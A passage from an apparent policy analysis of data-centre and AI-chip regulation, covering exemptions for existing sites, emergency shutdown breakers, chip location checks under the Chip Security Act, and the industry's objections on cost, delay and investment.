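| Singapore's licences | Passed, with details to follow | Included; the minister will work with older sites that need time |
| UK registration duty | Bill | Included, with three months to register |
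| UK Data Centre Covenant | Policy | Encouraged to comply, but with less to gain once connected |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | By the committee's text, chips already abroad are affected only if someone moves them |
| AI diffusion rule | Rescission announced in May 2025 | None |

Exemptions are common in electricity rules. Pennsylvania's new model terms for customers above 50 megawatts also leave existing customers on their old terms but let them opt in to the new ones, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026). Load added at an existing site counts as new load. Similarly, a 60-megawatt data centre is exempt from the Texas standards while it stays that size but has to meet them if it expands to 80 megawatts.

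Such a trigger suits electrical equipment, because an owner who is expanding is already buying switchgear. But an operator can avoid the trigger by replacing old accelerators with faster ones that use no more power. A rule for AI emergencies should therefore also apply when an operator replaces a hall's racks or rewires its busways.

Transition periods work well for registers, contact details and logs, which cost little to add. They work less well for breakers, because three months is not enough time to order switchgear, let alone install it. The American wiretapping law addressed this problem by funding changes to old equipment. Published descriptions of the rules in the table mention no such funding. When two members of Singapore's parliament asked about support for upgrading older data centres, the minister acknowledged that the standards would be harder to meet at those sites and offered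 to work with operators that needed more time.

A reasonable compromise for shutdown equipment would require working contacts and a tested manual procedure within months. Breakers would have to be installed at the next major electrical work or by a fixed date. Without the date, an owner could postpone the work indefinitely.

### Industry's objections

Location checks seem to cost little, although companies object to the expense. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is the price of about 420 accelerators at $30,000 each. Audits, legal work and staff time would add to these costs. CSIS thinks the companies worry more about losing customers' trust than about the technical cost.

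Delay is a stronger objection. CSIS says that major changes to a chip take two to three years, while the original Chip Security Act allowed 180 days. The committee's version allows a year and requires only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Nvidia has already deployed location software, so that option looks achievable by the deadline. CSIS also warns that state-backed smugglers could fake the signals and that some data centres have no internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that inspections and company certifications are available for disconnected sites. It also accuses the industry of opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as evidence that the checks won't work.

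For buildings, the risk is that approval comes late or depends on an undefined standard. At $3.6 million a day, a one-week review would cost the example site more than the equipment and labour for the breakers. A regulator can avoid most of this cost by publishing the requirement before developers apply and checking compliance during commissioning tests that have to happen anyway.

Members of Singapore's parliament raised the remaining objection, asking whether the new duties would drive investment to regional rivals. Tan answered that clear rules give businesses certainty, and that a country short of land, power and water isn't trying to attract every megawatt. He also pointed out that Thailand had frozen approvals for new data centres in 2026 and that Spain and Australia were preparing legislation, so developers have fewer unregulated places to go.

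Access to power may matter more than regulation. Legal 500 reports that Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly after the network operator warned that adequate power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. In Texas, a year after Senate Bill 6, ERCOT was tracking requests for about 438 gigawatts, roughly 89 per cent of them for data centres. That is five times its grid's record demand, so many of the projects must be speculative, but the law has plainly not emptied the queue. Neither case involved a duty to stop AI workloads, which tenants might dislike more than a duty to help the grid.

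For chips, relocation means that foreign buyers choose another supplier. CSIS compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because of worries about US control through its software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would increase legitimate sales, because without them the government has to choose between blocking exports to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. That argument holds only if governments loosen other restrictions in return, which the committee's text as quoted doesn't require. It is also weaker for a remote off-switch, which foreign buyers would have much better reason to refuse than a location check.
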